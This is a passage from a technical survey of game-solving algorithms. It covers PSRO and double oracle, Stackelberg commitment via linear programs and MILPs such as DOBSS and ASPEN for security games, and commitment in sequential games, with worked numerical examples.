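5. Add the new policies, estimate the missing payoffs and repeat from step 3.

Step 5 can take a lot of computation even before any training. With 50 policies per player, adding one more for each player adds 101 entries to the table. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, estimating each entry with a standard error of 0.01 can take 10,000 games, or about a million games for the whole expansion.

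Training usually takes more computation. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reduces this by recording one set of games between the current mixtures and training all players' responses on it. These games contain few examples of actions that the current mixtures avoid, but a good response may depend on those actions. Adding exploration while recording games gave the best balance of accuracy and efficiency on Leduc. Occasionally training each player separately brought the accuracy close to that of standard PSRO, which needed the most games.

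The biggest drawback of using learned best responses is that the stopping test is no longer reliable. Failure to find an improvement proves that the strategies are an equilibrium when best responses are exact, but with learned responses it may only mean that training failed. The bounds on the game's value fail for the same reason. The (ε + δ) guarantee still applies in principle, but reinforcement learning normally provides no value for δ.

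A common substitute is to stop when the value of the restricted game changes by less than some threshold, as *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) explains. This rule can stop too early even with exact responses. In the bigger-number game, both players always have the same numbers available, so the restricted value is 0 in every iteration. The rule would stop at the second iteration, when the Nash gap is still 4 and the restricted game doesn't yet include the equilibrium strategy.

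Errors in the responses can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Wang and colleagues imitated imperfect training either by replacing the best response's action with a random one at each information set with probability 0.1, or by computing an exact response to only ten strategies sampled from the opponent's mixture. Keeping the full history gave the lowest exploitability on Leduc among the multiplicative-weights methods when responses were exact, but with either kind of error it did worse than the uniform reset, probably because it gave too much weight to early, noisy responses. A test with exact responses on a small game is therefore a poor way to choose the mixing rule for a large one.

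In zero-sum games, PSRO also has the problem that a response trained against an equilibrium mixture is not trained in situations the mixture never reaches. Lanctot and colleagues so give every policy a minimum probability, which is 1 percent with ten policies and an exploration rate of 0.1. This broadens the training, but the new policy is then a response to a mixture slightly different from the equilibrium.

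PSRO also mixes complete policies, so it has the same weakness as ordinary double oracle on game trees. A neural version of XDO avoids this by choosing, at each information set, which trained policy to use for the next action. It outperformed PSRO on a Leduc game with 20 copies of every action, though the advantage was smaller than with exact best responses. Each new policy adds another option at every information set, so the restricted game can eventually become harder to solve than the original.

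### A cheap test for a new game

A user can find out whether strategy generation suits a game by tracking how the restricted game grows, first on small versions of the game and then in a short run on the full game.

1. Build three or four small versions that differ in whatever makes the real game large, such as the number of turns or bet sizes. It is important to vary the right feature, because the poker experiments gave different results for extra raises and extra bet sizes.

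2. Solve each version with double oracle until the Nash gap is acceptably small. After every iteration, record the number of sequences in the restricted game, the gap, and the time spent on best responses and on the restricted game. Solve the same versions with the full linear program and a current form of CFR for comparison.

3. Compare the growth of the final restricted game with that of the full game. If the full game grows tenfold at each step and the restricted game only doubles, a game 1,000 times larger would need a restricted game about eight times larger. If the restricted game grows nearly as fast as the full one, double oracle will add overhead and save little. The number of iterations should also rise slowly.

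4. Run a few dozen iterations on the real game. Fewer new sequences per iteration and a falling gap are good signs. If the gap stays flat, look at what the algorithm is adding. If bids creep up one unit at a time, add some high bids to the starting set and try again. A flat gap alone does not rule out success.

5. Use the recorded times to decide what to improve. If best responses dominate, as in the search game, a better move order or a search written for the game will help most. If the restricted game dominates, try simplex with restarts or replace the linear program with CFR.

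If self-play solves the restricted game only approximately, the gap reflects both what the players could gain with strategies they already have and what they could gain with strategies the algorithm has not found. One way to separate the two on a small version of the game is to solve the restricted game exactly and compute best responses to that solution in the full game. If the exact solution's gap is small, the restricted game already contains good strategies and the solver needs more rounds, but if it is large, more rounds on the same restricted game will not help.

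## Computing a commitment in a one-shot game

In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is also the best commitment, so any of the three families of methods computes both. In a general-sum game, only linear programming finds the best commitment without changes to the method. The example below is the earlier two-by-two commitment game with 1 added to each of the leader's payoffs. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

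| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

### One game through all three families

Let *u* be the probability that the leader plays Up. The follower earns *u* from Left and 1 − *u* from Right. The linear programming method solves one program for each of the follower's actions. Each program maximizes the leader's expected payoff over the leader strategies that make that action a best response.

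| Follower's reply | Leader's payoff | Condition | Best *u* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 + *u* | *u* ≥ 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Right | 3 + *u* | *u* ≤ 1/2 | 1/2 | 3.5 |

The leader therefore commits to an even mix of Up and Down and gets 3.5. A leader who does not want to depend on how the follower breaks the tie can play Up slightly less often. Playing it with probability 0.49, for example, gives 3.49.

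Self-play ends with a payoff of 2. Up earns the leader 1 more than Down in either column, so each round of Down adds 1 to the leader's regret for not playing Up. Any rule that keeps regret small therefore soon stops playing Down, and the follower then learns to play Left. Regret matching that starts from uniform play reaches Up and Left in the third round and stays there. Self-play has worked as designed, since Up and Left is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

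Double oracle stops immediately if it starts from Up and Left, because each is a best response to the other. Solving the restricted game for a commitment instead of an equilibrium doesn't change this, because that game has only one cell. The result of this modified version depends on the starting point, since from Down and Right it would add Up, then Left, and find the value 3.5.

Both methods fail because regrets and best responses measure what the leader would gain if the follower's play stayed the same, and by that measure Down always loses 1. Down is valuable to a leader because it can move the follower from Left to Right, which is worth 2.

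### The general programs

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published the method of multiple linear programs in 2006. Write *R*ᵢⱼ and *C*ᵢⱼ for the leader's and the follower's payoffs when the leader plays row *i* and the follower plays column *j*. The program for column *j* is

maximize Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*R*ᵢⱼ over *x* ≥ 0, subject to Σᵢ *x*ᵢ = 1 and Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*C*ᵢₖ ≤ Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*C*ᵢⱼ for every other column *k*.

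With *m* rows and *n* columns, there are *n* linear programs, each with *m* unknowns, *n* − 1 inequalities and one equation. A program has no solution if its column is never a best response, but at least one program always has a solution. The highest optimal value among these programs is the leader's Stackelberg value. The method can ignore mixed replies because every action in an optimal mixed reply is itself optimal, and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Each program can be solved in polynomial time, so the whole method also takes polynomial time.

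A solver can often skip some of the programs. The leader's payoff from a reply is at most the largest leader payoff in that reply's column. In the example, the program for Right gives 3.5 and the largest leader payoff under Left is 2, so the program for Left is unnecessary. A solver can take the columns in descending order of this bound and stop when the next bound is no higher than the best value so far.

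Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, merge the programs into one. The merged program has an unknown *p*ᵢⱼ for every cell, with all the unknowns adding up to 1, and maximizes the leader's expected payoff Σ *p*ᵢⱼ*R*ᵢⱼ. For every pair of columns *j* and *k* it requires

Σᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ*C*ᵢₖ ≤ Σᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ*C*ᵢⱼ.

Some optimal solution puts all its weight in a single column. If a solution uses two columns, moving all the weight to the one with the higher leader payoff per unit of weight still satisfies the constraints and does not lower the objective. The remaining column is then a solution of one of the original programs.

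For a 50-by-50 game, the merged program has 2,500 unknowns and 2,450 inequalities, while the separate method solves 50 programs with 50 unknowns each. Conitzer and Korzhyk timed both with CPLEX on 50 games from each of several standard families. The merged program was usually much faster and was slower only on random zero-sum games. It was perhaps faster because the solver could discard poor columns early. In preliminary tests on larger games, the separate programs seemed to scale slightly better, which Conitzer and Korzhyk attribute to memory.

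The merged program also describes a different kind of commitment, in which the leader draws a cell from the distribution *p*, tells the follower its column and plays its row. The constraints ensure that the follower never gains by ignoring the advice. A correlated equilibrium must satisfy these constraints and the matching ones for the leader. Extra constraints cannot raise a maximum, so no correlated equilibrium gives the leader more than the best commitment does. This is a short proof of the result by von Stengel and Zamir mentioned earlier.

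### When the follower's type is unknown

A leader may face one of several types of follower, each with its own payoffs, and know only how likely each type is. Suppose that type A has the payoffs in the example, while type B earns 3 instead of 1 from Up and Left. Type B chooses Right only if *u* is at most 1/4. If *b* is the probability of type B, the leader has these options:

| Type A's reply | Type B's reply | Possible *u* | Leader's best expected payoff |
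|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 to 1/4 | 3.25 |
| Right | Left | 1/4 to 1/2 | 3.5 − 2*b* |
| Left | Left | 1/2 to 1 | 2 |
| Left | Right | None | – |

The leader should adapt to type B if its probability is above 1/8, and otherwise ignore it.

With *n* actions and *L* types, there are *n* to the power *L* combinations of replies. The Harsanyi transformation turns the problem into an ordinary matrix game with one column per combination, and the multiple-programs method then solves one program per column. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every game in polynomial time unless P = NP.

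A solver can still avoid writing out all the combinations. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, introduced DOBSS, the algorithm inside the Los Angeles airport system. It is a single MILP that uses the fact that each type chooses its reply independently. For each type *l*, a variable *q*ⱼ equals 1 if the type plays column *j* and 0 otherwise, and *a* is the type's expected payoff. The program requires exactly one *q*ⱼ to be 1, and for every column

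0 ≤ *a* − Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*C*ᵢⱼ ≤ (1 − *q*ⱼ)*M*,

where *C* holds that type's payoffs and *M* is a large number. The left inequality says that no column earns the type more than *a*. For the chosen column the right side is zero, so this column earns exactly *a* and is a best response. For the other columns *M* makes the right inequality harmless.

The leader's expected payoff contains products of unknowns, *x*ᵢ*q*ⱼ, so it is not linear. DOBSS makes an exact substitution, replacing each product with a new unknown *z*ᵢⱼ for each type. Its constraints put all of a type's *z* weight in the column that type chooses, and make the row totals the same for every type because the leader plays one mixture against all of them.

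The difference between a type's highest and lowest payoff is always a large enough value for *M*. A much larger value can cause errors, because solvers accept numbers that are only nearly whole. If *M* is a million and a solver accepts 0.999999 as 1, the follower's "best response" can be worse than another action by a full unit of payoff.

Paruchuri and colleagues tested the method on a game in which a robot patrols two houses in some order and a robber picks one house. With four houses and 14 types of robber, the robot has 12 routes and the robbers have about 268 million combinations of replies. DOBSS needs 672 continuous and 56 whole-number variables. They ran it on 20 random games per setting, with a limit of 30 minutes:

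| Houses | DOBSS, 14 types | Multiple linear programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Under 0.1 s | About 1,000 s for 14 types |
| 3 | Under 10 s | Finished only up to 7 types |
| 4 | Under 400 s | Finished only up to 5 types |

The times for multiple programs exclude the Harsanyi transformation, so the method's total time is longer. DOBSS's running time still grew exponentially with the number of types, as expected for an NP-hard problem. With a single type, the ordinary linear programs are the safer choice because they are guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

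The same experiments measured how much the patrol loses by playing a Nash equilibrium instead of committing to a strategy. With two or three houses, the best equilibrium for the patrol did as well as the optimal commitment. With four houses, its payoff was almost 8 percent lower on average.

### Adding leader strategies by reduced cost

The failure of double oracle does not rule out strategy generation for a leader. It has to choose new strategies by a different measure, which linear programming supplies. Suppose that the example has a third row:

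| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Third row | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

The leader earns less from this row than from Up or Down in both columns, so the row is never a best response. But it gives the follower a strong reason to choose Right.

Take the program for Right with only Up and Down. Its solution is the even mix, worth 3.5. The constraint that Left must not be better than Right has a dual value of 0.5. This means that if a mixture gives the follower one more unit of incentive to play Right, the leader can use it to gain 0.5 elsewhere, by playing Up more often. In general, if λₖ is the dual value of the constraint for column *k* and μ is that of the equation for the total probability, the score of row *i* in the program for column *j* is

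*R*ᵢⱼ + Σₖ λₖ(*C*ᵢⱼ − *C*ᵢₖ) − μ.

The third row scores 2 + 0.5 × 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. A positive score means the row can improve the solution. After adding it, the leader plays Up with probability 4/5 and the third row with probability 1/5, for a payoff of 3.6. The leader no longer plays Down, which now scores −0.2.

The score is the row's reduced cost, up to a sign convention, so choosing columns by it is ordinary column generation. If no row of the full game has a positive score, the restricted program's solution is optimal for that reply. The procedure also works from the starting point where double oracle failed. With only Up available, the program for Right has no solution, so the solver temporarily allows violations of the constraint at a heavy penalty. The penalty gives the constraint a large dual value, which gives Down a high score.

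If guards are interchangeable and each can protect any one target, a program needs only the probability that each target is covered, since the payoffs depend on nothing else. But an air marshal flies a tour that covers several flights, so some sets of coverage probabilities don't correspond to any real schedule.

In *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules*, Jain, Kardeş and colleagues give an example with three marshals and five flights arranged in a circle. Each tour covers two neighbouring flights, and each flight takes at most one marshal. Only two tours can run at once, so the best schedule covers each flight with probability 0.8. An earlier program, ERASER-C, calculated a coverage probability of 1 for every flight. The defender would therefore expect a payoff of 1 but actually get −0.2.

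A correct program needs a probability for every joint schedule, meaning every feasible assignment of all the marshals. With 1,000 tours and 10 marshals there can be about 10²³ of them. The algorithm of Jain and colleagues, ASPEN, generates only those it needs:

1. Assume that the attacker chooses a particular flight, and solve the corresponding linear program with a few joint schedules.
2. Use the dual values to put a price on covering each flight. The score of a joint schedule is the sum of the prices of its flights minus a constant.
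3. Find the joint schedule with the highest score and add it if the score is positive. Repeat until no schedule has a positive score.
4. Move on to another flight, unless an upper bound shows that none of the remaining flights can give the defender a better result.

Step 3 is a network-flow problem. Each tour is a path through its flights, each marshal is one unit of flow, and an extra path carries the marshals who stay at home. The flow has to be in whole units. Otherwise, in the five-flight example, half a marshal on each of the five tours would appear to cover every flight.

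This combination of column generation with a search over whole-number choices is called branch and price. The bounds in step 4 come from a simplified game without the scheduling rules, in which the defender does at least as well. These bounds were essential. On games with 200 flights, 600 tours and 10 marshals, ASPEN generated 126 joint schedules on average, while branch and price with the usual bounds generated 1,532 within its 30-minute limit. With 1,000 tours of five flights each, ASPEN generated 941 joint schedules for 10 marshals and 1,124 for 20, so the number it needed grew far more slowly than the number of possible joint schedules.

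### Double oracle on road networks

Ordinary double oracle works if the security game is zero-sum, because the best commitment is then the maximin strategy, which it finds. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, applied it to placing checkpoints on city roads, a problem the Mumbai police took up after the 2008 attacks. The attacker picks a route to a target, and the police pick a limited number of roads to block.

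Both sides have too many strategies to list, and the coverage probability of each road is not enough to determine the attacker's chance of meeting a checkpoint. Suppose a route uses two roads, each with a checkpoint half the time. The attacker's chance of meeting a checkpoint is 1/2 if the two roads always have checkpoints on the same days, and 1 if they never have them on the same day. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* attributes the lack of a simple coverage description in such games to this indirect relation between roads and targets. Double oracle avoids the problem by working with complete sets of checkpoints and complete routes.

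The best responses are harder to compute here than in the robot-routing problem of McMahan and colleagues. In that problem, losses add up along the route, so a shortest-path algorithm suffices. Here they do not, because an attacker caught at the first checkpoint loses nothing more at the second. The police have to choose the set of roads that intercepts the largest share of the attacker's current routes, which is a form of the NP-hard maximum coverage problem. Each iteration may therefore require solving an integer program.

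### Which security games are hardest

The number of guards affects running time as much as the number of targets does, and adding guards can raise or lower it. In *The Deployment-to-Saturation Ratio in Security Games*, Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe (2012) divided the defender's number of resources by the smallest number beyond which more would bring no benefit. As this ratio went from 0 to 1, running times rose and then fell, peaking near 0.5. The tests covered eight algorithms, five underlying solvers and three kinds of security game, with 100 random games per setting.

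| Algorithm and game | Resources at the peak | Resources at saturation | Ratio | Time at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple programs, 15 targets, 2 types | 8 | 15 | 0.53 | 27.9 s |
| DOBSS, 10 targets, 3 types | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.8 s |
| ERASER, 75 targets, 2 types | 37 | 75 | 0.49 | 1.8 s |
| ASPEN, 100 targets, tours of 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 6.4 s |
| ASPEN, 100 targets, tours of 4 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 28.9 s |

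The peaks lay between 0.48 and 0.54, always at the testable value closest to 0.5. The ratio of guards to targets would not have predicted the peaks, since it is only 0.2 and 0.1 at the peak in the two ASPEN rows, where one marshal covers several targets. The ASPEN figures also do not match the paper's description of saturation as the number of guards that covers every target. Forty marshals on two-target tours cover at most 80 of the 100 targets, so saturation there can only mean that further marshals do not help.

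Program size explains part of the peak for DOBSS and multiple programs, which list every way of placing the guards. With 15 targets, there are 15 ways to place one guard but 6,435 ways to place eight, so the program is largest when about half the targets are guarded. ERASER works with coverage probabilities, and its program hardly changes size with the number of guards. It has the same peak, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

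Jain and colleagues connect the peak to a phase transition, a sudden change in the probability that a problem has a solution. They took the median of the defender's best payoffs at a ratio of 0.5 and measured how often the defender could reach that payoff at other ratios. The probability changed from near 0 to near 1 around 0.5, and more abruptly with 150 targets than with 50. It crosses one half at 0.5 by construction, because the chosen payoff is the median there, so only the abruptness is evidence of a phase transition. Choosing a different payoff moves the transition to a different ratio.

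Many published benchmark comparisons had used ratios between 0.1 and 0.3, where the games are easier than in the middle range. Optimization also helps more in the middle range. With 50 targets, the optimal strategy beat a simple randomized rule by 5.07 units of payoff at a ratio of 0.5, but by only 0.21 at a ratio of 1. All these games had random payoffs, so the peak for a real airport or port could lie elsewhere.

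### Why a general-sum Nash equilibrium is not one linear program

A commitment requires only the follower to play a best response, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires both players to do so. For the row player, this means that every row played with positive probability must earn the maximum payoff against the column player's strategy *y*. Written as an equation, this condition multiplies each row's unknown probability by an expression in the column player's unknown probabilities, so it is not linear. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, which allows duality to remove these products.

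No linear program can have exactly the equilibria of the following coordination game as its solutions. Two players each choose A or B. Both get 2 if they both choose A, both get 1 if they both choose B, and otherwise they get nothing. Both matching pairs are equilibria. If two points solve a linear program, so does every point between them. But halfway between these two equilibria, each player chooses A or B with equal probability. Choosing A then earns 1 on average and choosing B earns 0.5, so each player would do better by always choosing A, and the halfway point is not an equilibrium.

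Finding a single Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists and can be found by following a path, but the path may be exponentially long. Ganzfried (2026) notes in *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium* that it is widely believed no polynomial-time algorithm exists, but that several methods do well in practice. Finding the equilibrium that is best for one player is NP-hard.

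The practical methods deal with the products in different ways:

- **Support enumeration** guesses which actions each player uses. The remaining conditions are linear, so each guess takes one linear program. It is fast if a small support exists, but with 20 actions per player there are about a trillion pairs of supports.
- **The Lemke–Howson algorithm** drops one of the equilibrium conditions and moves from corner to corner, much as simplex does, until all the conditions hold again. It always finds an equilibrium of a matrix game, usually quickly, but it can take exponentially many steps.
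- **Path-following methods** start from an altered game with an easy equilibrium and track the equilibrium as the game changes back. Hou (2026), in *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria*, adds a logarithmic term to the payoffs that keeps every probability positive, then gradually removes it. The path is smooth, which makes it easier to track numerically.
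- **MILPs** use a whole-number variable for each action to record whether the player uses it. They can also look for the best equilibrium by some criterion, as the program in the patrol experiments did.

### What self-play reaches in a general-sum game

Self-play still has a weaker guarantee. If both players' average regrets go to zero, the frequencies of the action pairs they played approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a distribution over the cells of the table from which no player gains by deciding in advance to play one fixed action instead. The guarantee follows directly from the definition of regret.

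The players' separate average strategies need not be close to an equilibrium. Suppose a run of the coordination game alternates between both playing A and both playing B. Each player gets 1.5 per round, while always playing A would have earned 1 and always playing B 0.5, so both regrets are negative. But each player's average strategy is the even mix, and if both play it, each earns only 0.75. Either player could earn 1 by switching to A, a gain of 0.25, so the Nash gap summed over both players is 0.5. Anyone who uses CFR or regret matching on a general-sum game should measure the gap of the averages before calling them an equilibrium.

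A stronger learning rule reduces swap regret, which is what a player would have gained by replacing one action with another in every round where they played it. If both players' average swap regrets go to zero, the record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single linear program can find a correlated equilibrium of a matrix game directly. With either method, the leader gets at most the commitment value. In the two-by-two example, the only correlated equilibrium is Up and Left, which gives the leader 2, compared with 3.5 from commitment.

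### Committing against a learner

In many applications the follower cannot see the leader's mixture and has to learn it from repeated play, but the leader can still obtain almost the Stackelberg value. If the leader plays Up with probability 0.49 in every round, a follower with small regret ends up playing Right nearly all the time, and the leader's average payoff approaches 3.49.

If the follower has no swap regret, a leader who varies the mixture over time cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan proved this in 2019, and the merged linear program gives a short argument for it. The program's constraints require that the follower would not gain by swapping one column for another, so the long-run frequencies of the cells satisfy them. The leader's average payoff is therefore at most the program's optimum, which is the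 Stackelberg value.

The dual value of 0.5 makes the bound exact in the example. In each of the four cells, the leader's payoff is at most 3.5 plus half of what the follower would gain by replacing Right with Left. For instance, the leader gets 4 at Up and Right, where the follower would gain 1, and 3 at Down and Right, where the follower would lose 1. The leader's average payoff over all rounds is therefore at most 3.5 plus half the follower's average swap regret, which goes to zero.

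Ordinary regret is not enough protection once the follower has three actions. Consider this game:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's Stackelberg value is 0. Suppose the follower always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, and the leader plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. The follower plays Left until Left's total payoff falls from 50 to 0, which takes 50 rounds of Down. Right then has the highest total, because Middle has not yet made up its losses from the first half. The follower plays Right for the last 450 rounds, and the leader receives 2 in each, for an average of 0.9 over all 1,000 rounds.

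The follower has no regret in the ordinary sense, because no fixed action would have earned a positive total. But replacing Right with Middle in those 450 rounds would have earned 450. Multiplicative weights, which keeps regret small against any opponent, can be exploited in nearly the same way because it puts most of its probability on the action with the highest total so far. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) cites an auction in which a seller can take the entire surplus of a bidder who uses certain low-regret rules.

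They also reverse the roles, so that the learner commits to a whole learning algorithm and an opponent of unknown type, who knows the algorithm, chooses the best sequence of actions against it. If the algorithm must have low regret, a linear program finds the best one in time polynomial in the number of actions and types. In effect, the algorithm specifies a pattern of joint play for each type and switches to a no-swap-regret rule if the opponent departs from it. DOBSS solves the one-shot version, which is NP-hard, where the learner commits to a single mixed strategy against an opponent with several possible types.

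## Computing a commitment in a sequential game

In a one-shot game, the leader can find the best commitment by solving one linear program per follower action. In a game tree, each of the follower's pure strategies is a complete plan, so the same method would need exponentially many programs. The leader's commitment also covers situations that may never arise. The leader can threaten to respond to a certain branch with an action that reduces its own payoff, and it loses nothing if the threat deters the follower, because it never has to take that action.

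The following small tree, adapted from Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, will serve as an example. The follower moves first and chooses Leave or Stay. Leaving ends the game with −1 for the leader and 2 for the follower. After Stay, the follower chooses Left or Right, and the leader then picks one of two outcomes, with the leader's payoff first:

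| Follower's choice | One outcome | The other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Right | 0, 1 | 1, 3 |

The leader wants the payoff of 4, but the follower stays only if its expected payoff is at least 2. After Left, the leader can offer that much only by always picking (0, 2), which gives the leader 0. After Right, the leader can commit to (1, 3). The best commitment therefore gives the leader 1.

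### Where the hardness comes from

A linear program solves zero-sum trees in polynomial time even though the players have just as many plans, so the number of plans does not by itself make the problem hard. In a general-sum tree, the leader also has to decide which plan to induce, and a concession from the follower in one part of the tree limits what the follower will concede elsewhere.

Bošanský and colleagues prove this with the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a budget. In their game, the leader secretly picks one of *N* items, while the follower either guesses the item, which ends the game, or lets play continue. High stakes on the guess force the leader to pick every item equally often. If play continues, the players face a small matrix game for the chosen item, which has value *v* and weight *w*:

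| | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Include | *Nv*, −*Nw* | 0, −*Nw* |
| Exclude | *Nv*, −*Nw* | 0, 0 |

If the leader commits to Include, the follower loses *Nw* either way and breaks the tie by accepting, so the leader gets *Nv*. If the leader plays Exclude with any positive probability, the follower strictly prefers to refuse, so the leader gets nothing from partly including an item. Averaged over all items, the follower loses the total weight of the included ones. By guessing, the follower loses the budget on average, so the follower lets play continue only if the included items' total weight is within the budget. With weights 6, 5 and 5, values 9, 7 and 7, and a budget of 10, a leader who picks items uniformly should include the last two and get 14, although the first has the most value per unit of weight.

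Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer had shown in 2010 that computing a commitment in a game tree is NP-hard if the game has either chance moves or hidden information. The knapsack game shows that simultaneous moves also make the problem NP-hard. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a tree is still only PPAD-complete, so commitment is harder than Nash equilibrium in trees, the reverse of the ranking in one-shot games. The right-hand column of the table covers a leader who may also send the follower recommendations, a variant that helps to solve the ordinary problem.

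| Game tree | Ordinary commitment | Commitment with recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Players alternate and see everything, no chance | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Players alternate and see everything, with chance | NP-hard, but easy to approximate | Polynomial |
| Simultaneous moves, otherwise everything visible | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Hidden information, no chance | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Hidden information and chance | NP-hard | A linear program gives an upper bound for ordinary commitment |

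Chance matters because it can multiply the number of separate pieces in the set of outcomes the leader can bring about. We can plot this set for each node, with the follower's payoff on the horizontal axis and the leader's on the vertical axis. At a leader node, mixing adds the points between outcomes. At a follower node, only outcomes that give the follower no reason to switch remain, and the outcomes of different actions form separate pieces. A chance node combines every piece from one branch with every piece from the others, so *k* branches with two pieces each can produce 2ᵏ combinations. If the leader can send recommendations, mixing is also possible at follower nodes, and the pieces merge into one convex set with at most as many corners as there are leaves.

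For alternating games with chance, Bošanský and colleagues also give an approximation scheme. At each node it stores a table that lists, for each rounded level of the leader's payoff, the most the leader can offer the follower. It doesn't round the follower's payoffs, because a tiny error could change the follower's choice. For a tree of size *T* and height *H* in which the leader's payoffs span a range *U*, the running time is proportional to *T*(*UH*/ε)³, where ε is the largest loss the leader accepts. Halving ε therefore multiplies the running time by eight. They conjecture that no such scheme exists for games with simultaneous moves.

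### The sequence-form MILP

*Sequence-Form Algorithm for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, by Bošanský and Čermák, gives the first exact algorithm designed for these games. It represents the players' strategies by sequence weights, *x* for the leader and *y* for the follower, and restricts the follower's weights to 0 or 1, since the leader can again ignore mixed replies.

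Write *q* for the probability of the chance moves on the way to a leaf, and *u* for the leader's payoff there. Each leaf also has an unknown *p*, which stands for the product of the two players' weights. The program maximizes the sum of *q* · *u* · *p* over all leaves. Besides the usual flow constraints on *x* and *y*, it has the following constraints:

| Constraint | Applies to |
|---|---|
| *V*(*I*) = *s*(σ) + *F*(σ) + sum of *V*(*J*) | Every follower sequence σ |
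| 0 ≤ *s*(σ) ≤ (1 − *y*(σ))*M* | Every follower sequence σ |
| 0 ≤ *p* ≤ *x* and *p* ≤ *y*, for the sequences that end at the leaf | Every leaf |
| Sum of *q* · *p* = 1 | All leaves together |

*I* is the information set at which the follower takes the last action of σ, and the sets *J* are the follower's next information sets after σ. *F*(σ), which is linear in *x*, is the follower's expected payoff at leaves that follow σ directly. The slack *s*(σ) measures how much worse the last action of σ is than the best action at *I*. As in DOBSS, the second constraint uses a large number *M* to force this slack to zero only for the sequences the follower uses.

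In the example, suppose the leader commits to (4, 0) after Left and (1, 3) after Right. Left is worth 0 to the follower and Right is worth 3, so *V* is 3 at this choice and the slack of Left is 3. At the initial choice, *V* is again 3 and the slack of Leave is 1. Only Stay and Right have zero slack, so *y* must select them.

The constraints on *p* replace a product of unknowns. Since *y* is 0 or 1, the smaller of *x* and *y* equals their product. The last constraint prevents the program from setting *p* to zero at leaves where the leader would lose. The printed version omits *q* from this constraint, which is correct only if the game has no chance moves. After a coin toss, for example, both leaves can have *p* = 1, so the sum without *q* is 2.

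The program grows linearly with the tree and has one binary variable per follower sequence. Bošanský and Čermák compared it with three alternatives on a general-sum variant of the search game from the double oracle experiments. Times are in seconds, and a dash means the method did not finish.

| Method | 4 turns | 5 turns | 6 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all plans, multiple linear programs | 89 | 7,764 | – |
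| Table of all plans, DOBSS | 122 | 3,067 | – |
| One sequence-form linear program per follower plan | 41 | 2,485 | – |
| Sequence-form MILP | 19 | 676 | 22,847 |

On random games with 4,000 follower plans, solving multiple linear programs on the full table took more than 80 minutes, while the MILP took 0.225 seconds. But the number of plans is a poor guide to the MILP's running time on a different kind of game. The MILP took over six hours on the six-turn search game, which has only 470 follower plans but 860,000 nodes.

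In practice, a leader rarely knows the follower's payoffs exactly. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) lets the follower's payoff at each leaf lie anywhere in a given interval and maximizes the leader's worst-case result. The follower knows the true payoffs and responds to them, so the leader does not need to make one plan optimal for every possible payoff. The resulting MILP grows with game size at the same rate as the MILP for known payoffs.

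### A bound from recommendations

Čermák, Bošanský and colleagues, in *Using Correlated Strategies for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, start from an easier problem in which the leader draws a joint plan at random from an announced distribution and recommends an action to the follower at each information set the follower reaches. The follower must never gain by ignoring a recommendation. Ordinary commitment is the special case in which the leader always recommends the same actions, so the leader's best value with recommendations is an upper bound on its best value under ordinary commitment.

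In a one-shot game, the two values are equal. In a tree, the leader can gain from recommendations because the follower may have to make one decision before hearing the next recommendation. The follower in the example decides whether to stay before learning whether the leader will recommend Left or Right, so the two outcomes need to be worth 2 only on average:

| Recommendation | Probability | Leader's choice after Left | Leader's choice after Right | Expected payoffs |
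|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/2 | An even mix of (4, 0) and (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 2, 1 |
| Right | 1/2 | (4, 0) | (1, 3) | 1, 3 |

A follower who hears "Left" expects 1, and would also get 1 by switching to Right because of the threat of (0, 1). A follower who hears "Right" gets 3, and would get 0 by switching. Staying is therefore worth 2 on average, the same as leaving. The leader gets 1.5, compared with 1 from ordinary commitment. *Incremental Strategy Generation for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Černý, Bošanský and Kiekintveld) uses the same example, but there the follower gets only 1 by leaving. This seems to be a misprint, because an ordinary commitment would then already be worth 2.

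The linear program for this problem uses a correlation plan. For a leader sequence and a follower sequence, the plan contains the probability that the leader plays the one and recommends the other. Only relevant pairs need an entry, meaning pairs whose decisions can affect each other. The constraints are of two kinds:

- If either player's sequence is held fixed, the probabilities obey the other player's flow constraints.
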